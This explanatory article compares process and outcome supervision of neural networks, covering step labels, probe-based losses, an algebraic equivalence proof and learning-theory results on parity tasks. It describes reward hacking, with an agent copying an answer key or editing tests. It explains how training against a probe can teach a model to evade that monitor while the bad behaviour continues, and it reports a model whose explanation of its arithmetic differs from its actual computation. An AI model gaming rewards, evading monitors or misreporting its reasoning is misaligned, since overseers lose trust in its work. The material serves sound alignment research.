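# Process supervision versus outcome supervision in training neural networks

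## Supervising answers, written steps and internal activations

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a neural network during training. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the network's final output or its result, such as whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. Process supervision gives feedback on intermediate steps, much as a mathematics teacher might mark a student's working instead of the final answer. The choice is harder to define for a neural network because its "working" can mean the text it writes, the actions it takes or the activations passed between its layers, and these may be inconsistent with one another.

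### How a network computes and how training changes it

A neural network processes numbers in a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input into new numbers, each later layer transforms the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. A three-layer network with input x and output y can be written as h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁) and y = f₃(h₂). The numbers that make up h₁ and h₂ are activations. Each is the value that one unit, or "neuron", takes on a given input. The strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, determine what each layer computes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network develops these detectors during training, without anyone programming them.

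Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a target. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples. If the loss is a sum, each part is called a loss term. The calculation runs backwards from the output through all the layers, so a target for y alone still changes the weights that produce h₁ and h₂. However, it constrains those activations only through their effect on y.

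A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model can therefore write out steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for what follows. Developers now train models to produce a lot of this written reasoning, also called "chain of thought".

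Developers can often judge an answer even when they have no example answer for the network to copy. In such cases they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule for choosing the next action or token in a given situation. In mathematics and programming, software can often compute the reward by checking the result. Such checks can miss what the designers cared about, and the policy may then earn high reward in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may edit the tests that its program was supposed to pass.

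### Marking what a model writes

A short word problem shows what each kind of feedback would apply to. It comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? Three outings at two masks each make 6 masks a day, so he uses 12 in two days.

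*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution to this problem by a model trained with reinforcement learning on correct final answers alone. The solution's first line correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. The next line asserts that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which the last line gives as the answer. The researchers picked the example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

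They also trained reward models, which are networks that score another model's work, using two labelling rules that would mark this solution differently. For an outcome reward model, every line is labelled "correct" if the final answer matches the answer key, so all three lines pass. For a process reward model, a person looks for the first major mistake, then labels the lines before it correct and everything from there on incorrect. The opening line passes, but the line about days fails, and so does the final "12", even though it is the right answer.

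Both rules label every line, so outcome supervision and process supervision differ in what the labels depend on, not where they are placed. A mistake at the very end would change the outcome label on the opening line but not its process label.

A wrong method can reach the right answer without containing obvious nonsense. Suppose a model adds the two masks to the two days, gets 4, and multiplies by the three daily outings. The answer is still 12, because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2, so feedback on the answer rewards this method as much as the sound one. With five days instead of two, the sound method gives 30 and the faulty one gives 21. A large and varied set of problems would therefore expose this mistake through answers alone, but some faulty solutions will always reach the right answer by luck. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions only by their final answers, and they acknowledged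 that flawed reasoning sometimes reached the right number and counted as correct.

### Marking what an agent does

In GSM8K solutions, calculations appear inside double angle brackets. When a trained model begins a calculation there, such as "3*2", a calculator supplies the result instead of the model. Writing "3*2" is thus a small action with an effect outside the network. AI agents take long sequences of such actions, pursuing goals with tools such as a web browser or a computer interface.

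Suppose an agent must submit the number of masks and has a calculator and a folder of files. In one run, it might send 3 × 2 to the calculator, then 6 × 2, and submit 12. In another, it might find the answer key in the folder and copy 12 from it. Outcome feedback gives both runs full reward, although the copying is reward hacking. Process feedback would rate each action as the agent takes it, approving the two calculations and marking the agent down for opening the answer key. A judge could rate these actions without seeing the agent's written reasoning.

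Uesato and colleagues noted that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, and that reasoning steps were the only actions their task allowed. They also warned that a person who marks individual steps may be judging the steps themselves or relying on how things turned out afterwards. For example, if a judge approves of opening the answer key because runs that do so usually end with the answer 12, this is still outcome supervision, even though the judge marks each action.

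### Marking what happens inside the network

If the model answers "12" at once, with no written steps and no tools, any steps it takes are in its activations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes such steps in a different question. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity that represented Texas appeared inside the network before the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output changed to Sacramento. The replacement is more important evidence than the observation because it shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step. More recent models can carry out longer chains of this kind without writing anything down.

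The same work shows that a model's explanation of its reasoning can differ from the computation in its activations. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anyone grading that explanation would have been assessing a procedure the network had not used. However, Claude gave this explanation after answering, and reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer because the model processes it as input. Anthropic also cautioned that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

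Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems in the style of GSM8K, many of which mentioned quantities that the solution did not need. The model solved 99 per cent of new problems of the same kind. It almost never computed an unnecessary quantity, because it had worked out which quantities the answer required before it wrote the first step. Its activations already contained this information, and they also made some of its mistakes predictable before any text appeared.

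Ye and colleagues obtained these results with probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. To build one for the mask problem, a researcher would run the network on thousands of similar problems, record the activations of one layer, and fit the classifier to predict the number of masks per day. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that linguists and computer scientists used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019 and built a large catalogue of the information that activations contain. The survey urges care in interpreting such findings, because information may be present in a layer without affecting the answer. The swap of Texas for California is therefore stronger evidence than a probe alone would have been.

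An interpretability reading is any number computed from a network's internals and taken to show what the network represents, such as a probe's output. Process supervision of activations would use these readings as feedback. For instance, a developer might add a loss term that is small when the probe finds a 6 in the middle layers. But in this problem, a 6 could be the number of masks per day or the number of outings in two days, which also leads to 12 at two masks per outing. A 4 is also ambiguous. It could be the result of the faulty sum 2 + 2, or the number of masks that one daily outing uses over two days, from which three daily outings correctly give 12. The words around a number in a written solution show which quantity it is, but a researcher has to establish the meaning of an activation separately. A developer who insists on one value may penalise a network for a sound method.

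Some researchers already apply the terms "outcome" and "process" to hidden computation. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) deals with models that reason in "latent tokens", which are positions in the sequence that hold internal numbers instead of words. In the outcome version, the loss covers only the answer tokens, and the model has to find useful internal representations without guidance. The alternative starts with written solutions. Training compresses the first few steps into latent tokens while still supervising the remaining written steps, then compresses more of them until only the answer has a target. In both versions the targets are written words and numbers, and nobody specifies what the latent tokens should contain.

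### Where the terms came from

Earlier work often called the supervision of intermediate steps "strong supervision". The current terms go back to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. The post described a spectrum from process-based systems, which people build out of steps they understand and supervise directly, to outcome-based systems, which are optimised as a whole for final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process-based systems mainly because they considered them safer, and credited most of any new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published what they believed to be the first empirical paper on the distinction, which compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K.

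The terms "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" became standard in May 2023. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defined process supervision as rewarding each correct step of reasoning and outcome supervision as rewarding the correct final answer. The paper behind that announcement, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), used the terms more narrowly. It compared two ways of training a reward model and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. For process supervision, people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model learned to predict the labels. Much later work has followed this pattern. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers labels from people, from automatic procedures and from mixtures of the two.

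The safety literature kept a broader meaning of process supervision, which has caused confusion. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), Steven Byrnes first took the proposal to mean that people could see what an AI was doing. After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, Byrnes concluded that Karnofsky meant something else. In Karnofsky's version, supervision applies to the AI's proposed actions and not to its activations. The AI may think for five hours unobserved, provided that it cannot act on the world in that time and that the step it then proposes is evaluated in training before anyone carries it out.

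### More targets, or a different kind of training?

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the definitions a mathematical form. Under outcome supervision a learner sees complete attempts, each with its result. Under process supervision it also sees, for every step, whether that step was valid. Between the two lies a setting with a label on every k-th step. Raise k to the length of the whole attempt and only the result remains. On this definition the difference is one of quantity, and practice offers some support for that view. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model to imitate complete human solutions, which they counted as a process-based method, each problem supplied hundreds of target tokens. A final answer supplies between one and four. The procedure that adjusts the weights has no special mode for steps. A developer can write

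total loss = answer loss + λ × step loss,

with λ setting how much the steps count, and run gradient descent as before. Even Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since every layer uses whatever weights make the network as a whole work well.

Other features of the examples are harder to describe as adding more targets. The answer key contains only the answer, 12, so somebody has to supply the judgement that copying 12 from a file is a bad way to get it, or the knowledge of which activation represents masks per day, and may get these wrong. Some proposals, including Karnofsky's, also withhold the real-world result from training entirely. This restricts what the feedback may depend on, which adding labels cannot do. A network trained to satisfy a probe could also change how it represents a quantity while still computing the answer as before.

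Is training a network on its intermediate quantities, whether sentences, actions or activations, a different kind of training, or the same kind with more targets? The answer bears on whether interpretability readings, which researchers mostly use to check what a network is doing, can also be used to train it.

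## The argument that a loss on an intermediate quantity is ordinary supervision

A short proof shows that process supervision is the same kind of training as outcome supervision, with more targets, at least for networks that learn by gradient descent from a fixed set of examples. It consists of writing out the full loss and then changing what counts as the output.

### Rewriting the loss

Take a network that turns an input x into an answer y by way of hidden states h₁, h₂ and so on, where a hidden state is the set of activations at one layer. A reading r_k turns the hidden state h_k into a number. It may simply pick out one activation, or it may be a probe. The developer has a target y* for the answer and a target t_k for each of K readings. Training then reduces the loss

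L = d(y, y*) + λ₁ d(r₁(h₁), t₁) + … + λ_K d(r_K(h_K), t_K).

Here d measures how far a value is from its target, for example the squared difference, and each reading has its own weight λ_k.

We can treat the answer and the readings as a single output, Y = (y, r₁(h₁), …, r_K(h_K)), with targets T = (y*, t₁, …, t_K). L is a weighted sum of the distances between corresponding entries of Y and T, which is the loss developers use to train any network with several outputs. Every entry of Y depends only on the input and the weights, just as y does. The loss on intermediate quantities is therefore an ordinary supervised loss for a network with the same weights and a longer output.

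In the mask problem, suppose the network answers 11 when the target is 12, and a probe for masks per day reads 4 when the target is 6. With squared differences and λ = 0.5, the loss is (12 − 11)² + 0.5 × (6 − 4)² = 3. A network that outputs both 11 and 4, with the same targets and weighting, also has a loss of 3, and gradient descent would change its weights in the same way.

When two loss terms depend on the same hidden state, gradient descent adds their gradients. In 1994, Rich Caruana identified five ways in which extra outputs helped a network generalise, and traced all five to this addition at the shared hidden layer. Layers after the last point where an intermediate value is read out receive gradients only from the loss on the answer, so the extra loss terms do not directly train those layers to use the supervised values.

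Versions of the formula have been in print for years. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) describes attaching a small classifier to every hidden layer and adding a weighted sum of their losses to the final loss. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) treats "deep", "intermediate" and "auxiliary" supervision as names for one technique. The review distinguishes this technique from training with several losses at the last layer, but only by where the losses attach. If the later layers had spare units that carried h_k forward unchanged, the same loss could be attached at the last layer, with the same value and gradient.

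Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, reached the equivalence from the interpretability side. Byrnes defines an interpretability system as anything that takes in activations and outputs one or more numbers. This includes a linear probe, but also a team of researchers who pause the model after every pass, study its activations for a week and score them from 0 to 10 for signs of scheming. When a reader asked what distinguished such a system from any other, Byrnes replied that there was no sharp line between a model with a numerical interpretability system around it and a model with an auxiliary output head (a small extra layer that produces a second output), calling them "two ways of thinking about the same thing."

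The proof does not extend to the team of researchers. Gradient descent depends on how a small change in an activation would change the reading. Software can calculate this from a probe's formula, but a team of people has no such formula. Training can still use their score as a reward, which changes the weights by a different rule.

Because of this limit, the proof covers only some training on written steps. When a model learns to imitate worked solutions, it has a target token at every position and its loss is a sum over positions, so the proof applies directly. If the model instead writes its own steps and a judge scores them, gradients cannot pass through the random choice of each token in the usual way.

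### Where the targets come from

The algebra takes T as given, but in practice somebody has to supply every entry. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two datasets. For the knee X-ray dataset, which had 36,369 data points, radiologists had assessed ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird dataset had 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Its attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the majority value. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", all crows got it. These targets describe the species and may be wrong about the bird in a given photograph, in which case training penalises the network for reading the picture correctly.

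Answers need labels too, so the cost of labelling can't by itself make process supervision a different kind of training. The sharper difference is that several correct routes can lead to one answer, as in the mask problem. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers how GPT-2 small, an early language model, might add three numbers X, Y and Z. At a given layer it may have added none of them, any one of the three possible pairs, or all three. A developer who sets X + Y as the target has chosen one of those pairs, and the correct total gives no reason to prefer it. The same is true of more elaborate methods that train a network to follow a chosen causal structure, because the researcher supplies the structure, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out.

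A defender of the reduction can reply that final answers often depend on judgement too. In the X-ray task, radiologists assessed both the intermediate features and the network's final target, the overall severity of the arthritis. Software could check neither, so the extra targets were the same kind of label as the final one. In arithmetic, software can check the total, but the steps used to reach it are a matter of choice. How far intermediate and final targets differ in kind therefore depends on the task.

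### A value the network computes but does not use

Even if all the targets are correct, the reduction has another gap, which concerns what happens to a supervised value after the network computes it. A three-bit example shows this gap.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 0 or 1, and let the correct answer be their product, y = x₁·x₂·x₃, which is 1 only when all three are 1. The developer also supervises the intermediate value m = x₁·x₂. Consider a network with two hidden units, m and c. Each unit applies relu, a common operation that keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Two settings of the weights solve the task:

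- Stepwise network: m = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), c = relu(x₃), y = relu(m + c − 1).
- Bypass network: m = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), c = relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), y = relu(c).

The stepwise network computes the answer from m and x₃. The bypass network also computes m correctly but doesn't use it, because c already contains the answer. On all eight inputs, both networks give the right m and the right y, so both have zero loss. Their longer outputs Y = (y, m) are identical, so any loss that depends only on these values is the same for both networks, regardless of λ or the distance measure. With squared differences, the gradient at zero loss is also zero, so training that reaches the bypass network stays there.

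A researcher has to intervene on m to tell the two apart. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the procedure for a network that adds three numbers. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with its value from a run on another input, and continues the computation. If the network follows the program y = m·x₃, its answer should change whenever the program's answer does.

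| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Value put in place of m | Answer of the program m·x₃ | Stepwise network | Bypass network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap in the last row is uninformative, because x₃ = 0 makes the answer 0 whatever m is. The eight inputs give 64 ordered pairs, and the swap should change the answer in only 12 of them. The stepwise network matches the program on all 64. The bypass network matches it on 52 (81.25 per cent) and fails on exactly the 12 where the swap should change the answer. A network can therefore score above 80 per cent on this test even if its value for m has no influence on its answer.

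*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls this score interchange intervention accuracy. It describes training with auxiliary heads as probing in which the network's own weights can change. Koh and colleagues point out that with such training, if the network predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the input, editing a predicted concept does not change the answer.

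Experiments by Geiger and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether training finds such bypasses in practice. In one task, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to report. They aligned four regions of a hidden layer with the four digits, and compared standard training with training that added a classifier to read the digit from each region. On a test set of combinations missing from the training set, standard training scored 20.60 per cent on interventions, and training with the classifiers scored 20.50. Both networks also got every test answer wrong, so the low scores may partly reflect a general failure on new combinations. In a navigation task, by contrast, adding classifiers raised the score from 44 to 68 per cent on new colours and from 36 to 46 per cent on new sizes. Supervising a value can thus make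 a network more likely to use it, but does not guarantee that it will.

Networks that never received intermediate targets also carry unused information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. In its last layers, probes could recover the total from the positions of individual shapes with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping the activations at those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered the total poorly. The study used one fairly small network and 20 pairs of images. Still, a developer who had supervised the count at those late positions would have started with a low step loss on values that did not affect the answer.

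The reading can even compute m itself. Suppose a hidden layer only copies x₁, x₂ and x₃, while the reading is a small network that calculates m as relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The step loss is zero, even though m occurs nowhere in the network that produces the answer. Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this in 2019, in which they gave each word a random label and tested how well a probe could learn those labels too. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a layer at which probes scored 97.5 per cent on a real language task and 91.9 per cent on the random one. When the scores are that close, the accuracy of a reading is weak evidence of what the layer represents.

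A defender of the reduction can answer the bypass network well by putting the intervention into the loss, as Geiger and colleagues did. During training, their method swaps an internal value in the network and uses the program's answer after the same swap as the target. On the digit task, this raised intervention accuracy on the test set to 94.85 per cent and the share of correct answers from 0 to 93.93 per cent. They also proved that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the program correctly describes how the network uses the chosen values.

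The algebra also covers this method, since the answer after a swap can be one more entry in Y. But the longer output includes behaviour in states that no input produces. In the bypass network, for example, m = 0 never occurs together with c = 1 without the swap. "Ordinary supervision" is broad enough to include both a loss that the bypass network satisfies and one that it fails. For anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers, that difference matters more than the fact that both losses are sums. Another remedy is to build the network so that it can compute its answer only from the supervised values, as Koh and colleagues did.

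### When training changes what a reading measures

In the three-bit example, m has an exact definition. Most interpretability readings are backed only by a correlation in past data, where a probe's output rose when the network did a certain thing. Training on that output can change the correlation, even when the human labels are accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) warns that when a network learns the concepts and the answer jointly, the concepts may drift from their intended meanings. For example, a unit meant to indicate whether an X-ray shows a bone spur might also pass on other facts about the image through small differences in its value.

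How training uses the reading affects which weights change. For a policy that produces an action or a text z, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give a general formula that splits the gradient in two. Applied to a reading r, it becomes

∂E[r]/∂w = E[∂r/∂w] + E[r̂ · ∂log p(z)/∂w],

where w is any weight, E is the average over attempts, p(z) is the probability that the policy produces z, and r̂ is the recorded reading, which the calculation treats as a constant. The term E[∂r/∂w] describes how the weight changes the reading on a given text. The other term describes how the weight changes which texts the policy produces.

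If a developer adds the reading to the loss on finished texts and lets the gradient pass through it, training uses E[∂r/∂w]. If the developer instead subtracts the reading from a reinforcement-learning reward, training uses only the term with r̂. That term can be computed without a formula for the reading, so a score from Byrnes's team of researchers would work just as well. It omits the direct effect of the weights on the reading, even though the policy's own activations produced that reading.

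The agent in the earlier example can either calculate the number of masks or copy it from an answer key. It copies with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a weight. A probe reads φ when the agent copies and 0 when it calculates. φ is another weight, which sets the strength of the activation that the probe measures. The average reading is pφ, and the developer penalises it to reduce copying.

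| How training uses the reading | Gradient for θ (tendency to copy) | Gradient for φ (strength of the activation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the reading | 0 | p |
| Reading as scalar reward | φp(1 − p) | 0 |

When the gradient passes through the probe's reading, training reduces φ and does not change θ. The probe eventually reads 0 while the agent copies as often as before, which is evasion. With the scalar penalty, φ stays the same and the agent copies less.

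In real networks, the same weights affect both the choice of text and the activations, so an update that makes one text less likely also moves the activations that a probe reads. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum post, argues that a scalar penalty based on the probe still has a different effect from a gradient passed through it. Suppose a probe flags 16 of 32 attempts as reward hacking. If the probe is accurate, very few of the other 16 are reward hacks that it missed, so a scalar penalty mostly reinforces attempts that avoided reward hacking. When the gradient passes through the probe, it is much easier to reduce the loss by rotating the activations slightly than by changing the behaviour.

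This argument is strongest at the start of training, when the probe is still as accurate as when the researchers built it. Byrnes cautioned in a footnote that if the policy happens upon a form of deception the probe misses, the reward will make it more common, and that a partial version that earns some reward may lead the policy there step by step. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough for a policy to learn activations that evaded a probe. An accurate reading can also be a poor reward for other reasons. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when the probe became part of the reward.

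One way to remove the direct effect is to take the probe's reading from a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a policy writes tasks, and a frozen model processes the finished text to produce the activations for the probe. For any given text, ∂r/∂w is exactly zero, so the policy cannot gain reward by shifting those activations directly, but it can still learn to write texts that mislead the probe.

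The algebra can be stretched to cover scalar rewards too. Schulman and colleagues show that software can obtain the update by differentiating a substitute loss, which for a penalty is r̂ · log p(z). This resembles a supervised loss in which the policy's own text is the target and the score is its weight. But the texts and scores change whenever the policy does, so there is no fixed list T as in the original proof.

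### What is left to evidence

When the targets are fixed and the readings are differentiable, the algebra shows that training on an intermediate quantity is the same procedure as ordinary supervision. Any difference in kind must then lie in the targets, in how the network uses the supervised values, or in how reliable the readings are. The three-bit example proves that perfect scores on both the answer and the intermediate value don't establish that the network uses the value.

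Neither result predicts how often training produces a bypass, or how quickly a reading loses its meaning. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) distinguishes between training with gradients through a probe and using the probe's score in a reward. Nanda considers the reward version less concerning, but does not know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients, and says that nobody should assume the answer in advance. One commenter guessed that the reward version would be worse, because a gradient through one probe would probably defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to evade many probes at once.

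## Proofs about how much step labels help a learner

Training on intermediate steps could make a task much easier to learn, even if it is ordinary supervision with a longer output. Several proofs quantify this benefit for a learner given correct steps along with correct answers. Rewards for steps that a policy generates itself need different proofs. Step labels can reduce either the sample complexity or the computational complexity of learning while leaving the other almost unchanged. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to rule out every bad rule, and computational complexity is the amount of computation needed to find a good rule once there are enough examples.

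### A parity task with eight bits

In a parity task, the learner receives strings of d bits and must output 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. It is not told which positions count. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies the version in which half of the positions count.

If d = 8 and positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 count, the input 01011100 has 1, 0, 1 and 0 in those positions. Two of these bits are ones, so the answer is 0. Under outcome supervision, the learner receives only the input and this answer. Process supervision could add running parities, which give the parity of the counted bits so far.

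| Label | Depends on | Value here | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | bits 2 and 3 | 1 | 28 |
| Second step | first step and bit 5 | 0 | 36 |
| Answer | second step and bit 8 | 0 | 45 |

The last column counts the ways to choose two values from the eight bits and any earlier labels. Without step labels, the learner has to find the right set of four positions among 70. With eight bits, either search is trivial. With 32 bits, there are 601,080,390 sets of 16 positions, but at most 1,035 pairs for each label.

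Wies and colleagues arranged their steps as a tree. In this example, they would take the parity of bits 2 and 3, then that of bits 5 and 8, and combine the two. Their proof relies on each label depending on only two earlier values, which is also true of running parities.

### Why the labels help gradient descent

Suppose a network has found positions 2, 3 and 5 but uses position 7 instead of 8. Its output is right whenever bits 7 and 8 are equal, which is half the time. Every other wrong set of positions also gives the right answer on exactly half of the inputs. A nearly correct set therefore scores no better than random guessing, and gradient descent has almost no small improvements to follow.

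Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, made this precise. They asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights changes when a different parity is the target, and proved that

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / (number of possible targets),

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not escape it. For 32 bits, half of which count, the variance is at most G² divided by 601 million. In their own experiment, any subset of the positions could count, and at around 30 bits the network made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time.

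For the first step label there are only 496 possible pairs at 32 bits, so the same bound allows a variance more than a million times larger. This is only an upper limit, so it does not show that gradient descent will succeed. Wies and colleagues proved that gradient descent can train a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state, to learn step labels that are simple functions of a few earlier values. Parity of two bits is such a function. If s is the number of ones among them, 2(s − 1)² − 1 is 1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ. With step labels, the network needs a number of training updates that is polynomial in d, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

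During training the network receives the correct earlier labels as input, but at test time it uses its own. Wies and colleagues proved that the error rate on the answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual labels. If each of the three labels in the example is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the answer is wrong at most 3 per cent of the time.

Without step labels, the answer depends on d/2 bits at once, and the guaranteed number of updates becomes exponential in d. Wies and colleagues combined their theorem with the one on gradients to conclude that gradient descent on answers alone stays close to chance unless it makes exponentially many updates. This negative result applies only to full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs before each update, whereas developers normally use small random batches. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020)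 proves that training with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a specially constructed starting point that does not depend on the target parity. No such guarantee exists for ordinary random starting points.

A polynomial number of updates can still be enormous. By the formula in the appendix of Wies and colleagues, the number of updates for parity grows roughly as the 48th power of the sequence length, d. Ignoring constant factors, 2ᵈ overtakes this only at about 450 bits. The theorem therefore shows how the number of updates grows with sequence length, but it is useless for estimating training time.

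Experiments suggest that the practical benefit starts much earlier. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on inputs of between 8 and 256 bits. At 32 bits it learned the task easily with step labels, but learned nothing from answers alone in over two million training steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar gap with images. Each input was a group of k images of a sloping line, and the answer was whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. They trained one network on the answer alone for 20,000 iterations, and another for only 2,500 iterations with an extra loss on the slope in each image. The second network did better, by a margin that grew quickly with k.

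### The answers already contain the information

The failure at 32 bits isn't due to a lack of data. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i counts and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives a linear equation in which it matters only whether the sum is odd or even. The input 01011100, with answer 0, gives v₂ + v₄ + v₅ + v₆ = 0 (mod 2). A learner with enough of these equations can solve them by elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. With 32 bits, 40 random examples leave a single solution more than 99.6 per cent of the time, and a computer finds it almost instantly.

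The barrier therefore lies in how the network is trained. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the separate gradients on a list of random inputs. Averaging the gradients over all inputs hides the parity.

Any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. Wies and colleagues proved that gradient training can learn any such function in polynomial time if the training data labels the output of every gate. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from answers alone, whatever the algorithm.

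However, whoever writes these labels must already know the circuit. In the parity example, writing the first step label requires knowing that positions 2 and 3 count. The proof therefore shows that a network can efficiently learn a known method from step labels, not that the labels help it discover one. The proof also uses a number of labels proportional to d, and Wies and colleagues left open whether a few labels would give a similar advantage.

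### A model of learning token by token

Most of the proofs about how many examples a learner needs use a model from *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025). A rule f generates T tokens, each based on the prompt and all earlier tokens. The last token is the answer, and the T − 1 tokens before it are the steps. Each training example contains the prompt and the last token under outcome supervision, or the prompt and all T tokens under process supervision. The same f produces every token, just as a language model uses the same weights throughout a text.

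The model assumes that the step labels are correct, that a rule in the learner's class produced them, and that only wrong final answers count toward the learner's error rate. The class is the set of rules the learner considers possible, such as all parities of eight bits.

Joshi and colleagues first showed that in this model too, learning can be computationally hard even when a modest number of examples is enough. They considered rules that give each of the last d bits a weight and output 1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold. With step labels, each token gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and standard software can solve these inequalities in polynomial time. From answers alone, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the task, again under cryptographic assumptions, even though a number of answers proportional to d² is enough to determine a good rule, however long the reasoning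 is. Step labels therefore reduce the computation needed here, but Joshi and colleagues did not know whether they also reduce the number of examples needed.

### How many examples long reasoning requires

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is, which learning theory usually measures by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least a" have VC dimension 1, because any single number can get either answer, but no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5. Parities of eight bits, with any set of positions allowed, have VC dimension 8. On the eight inputs that contain a single 1, each answer depends on a different position, so every pattern is possible.

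For an ordinary yes/no task, the number of examples needed to get the error rate down to ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Joshi and colleagues proved that when the learner sees only answers, T steps of reasoning can multiply the VC dimension by up to about T, and that some classes reach this factor. With step labels, the factor was at most log T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the logarithm in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proving that for two possible tokens and any class with a finite VC dimension, the number of step-labelled examples needed has an upper limit that does not depend on T.

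One of their constructions shows where the difference comes from. Each rule in the class has a hidden infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The VC dimension of this class is 1. Suppose the hidden sequence begins with T zeros followed by T random bits, and each prompt consists of between 1 and T zeros. After T steps, a prompt of j zeros leads to bit j + T, so each prompt length has its own random bit as the answer.

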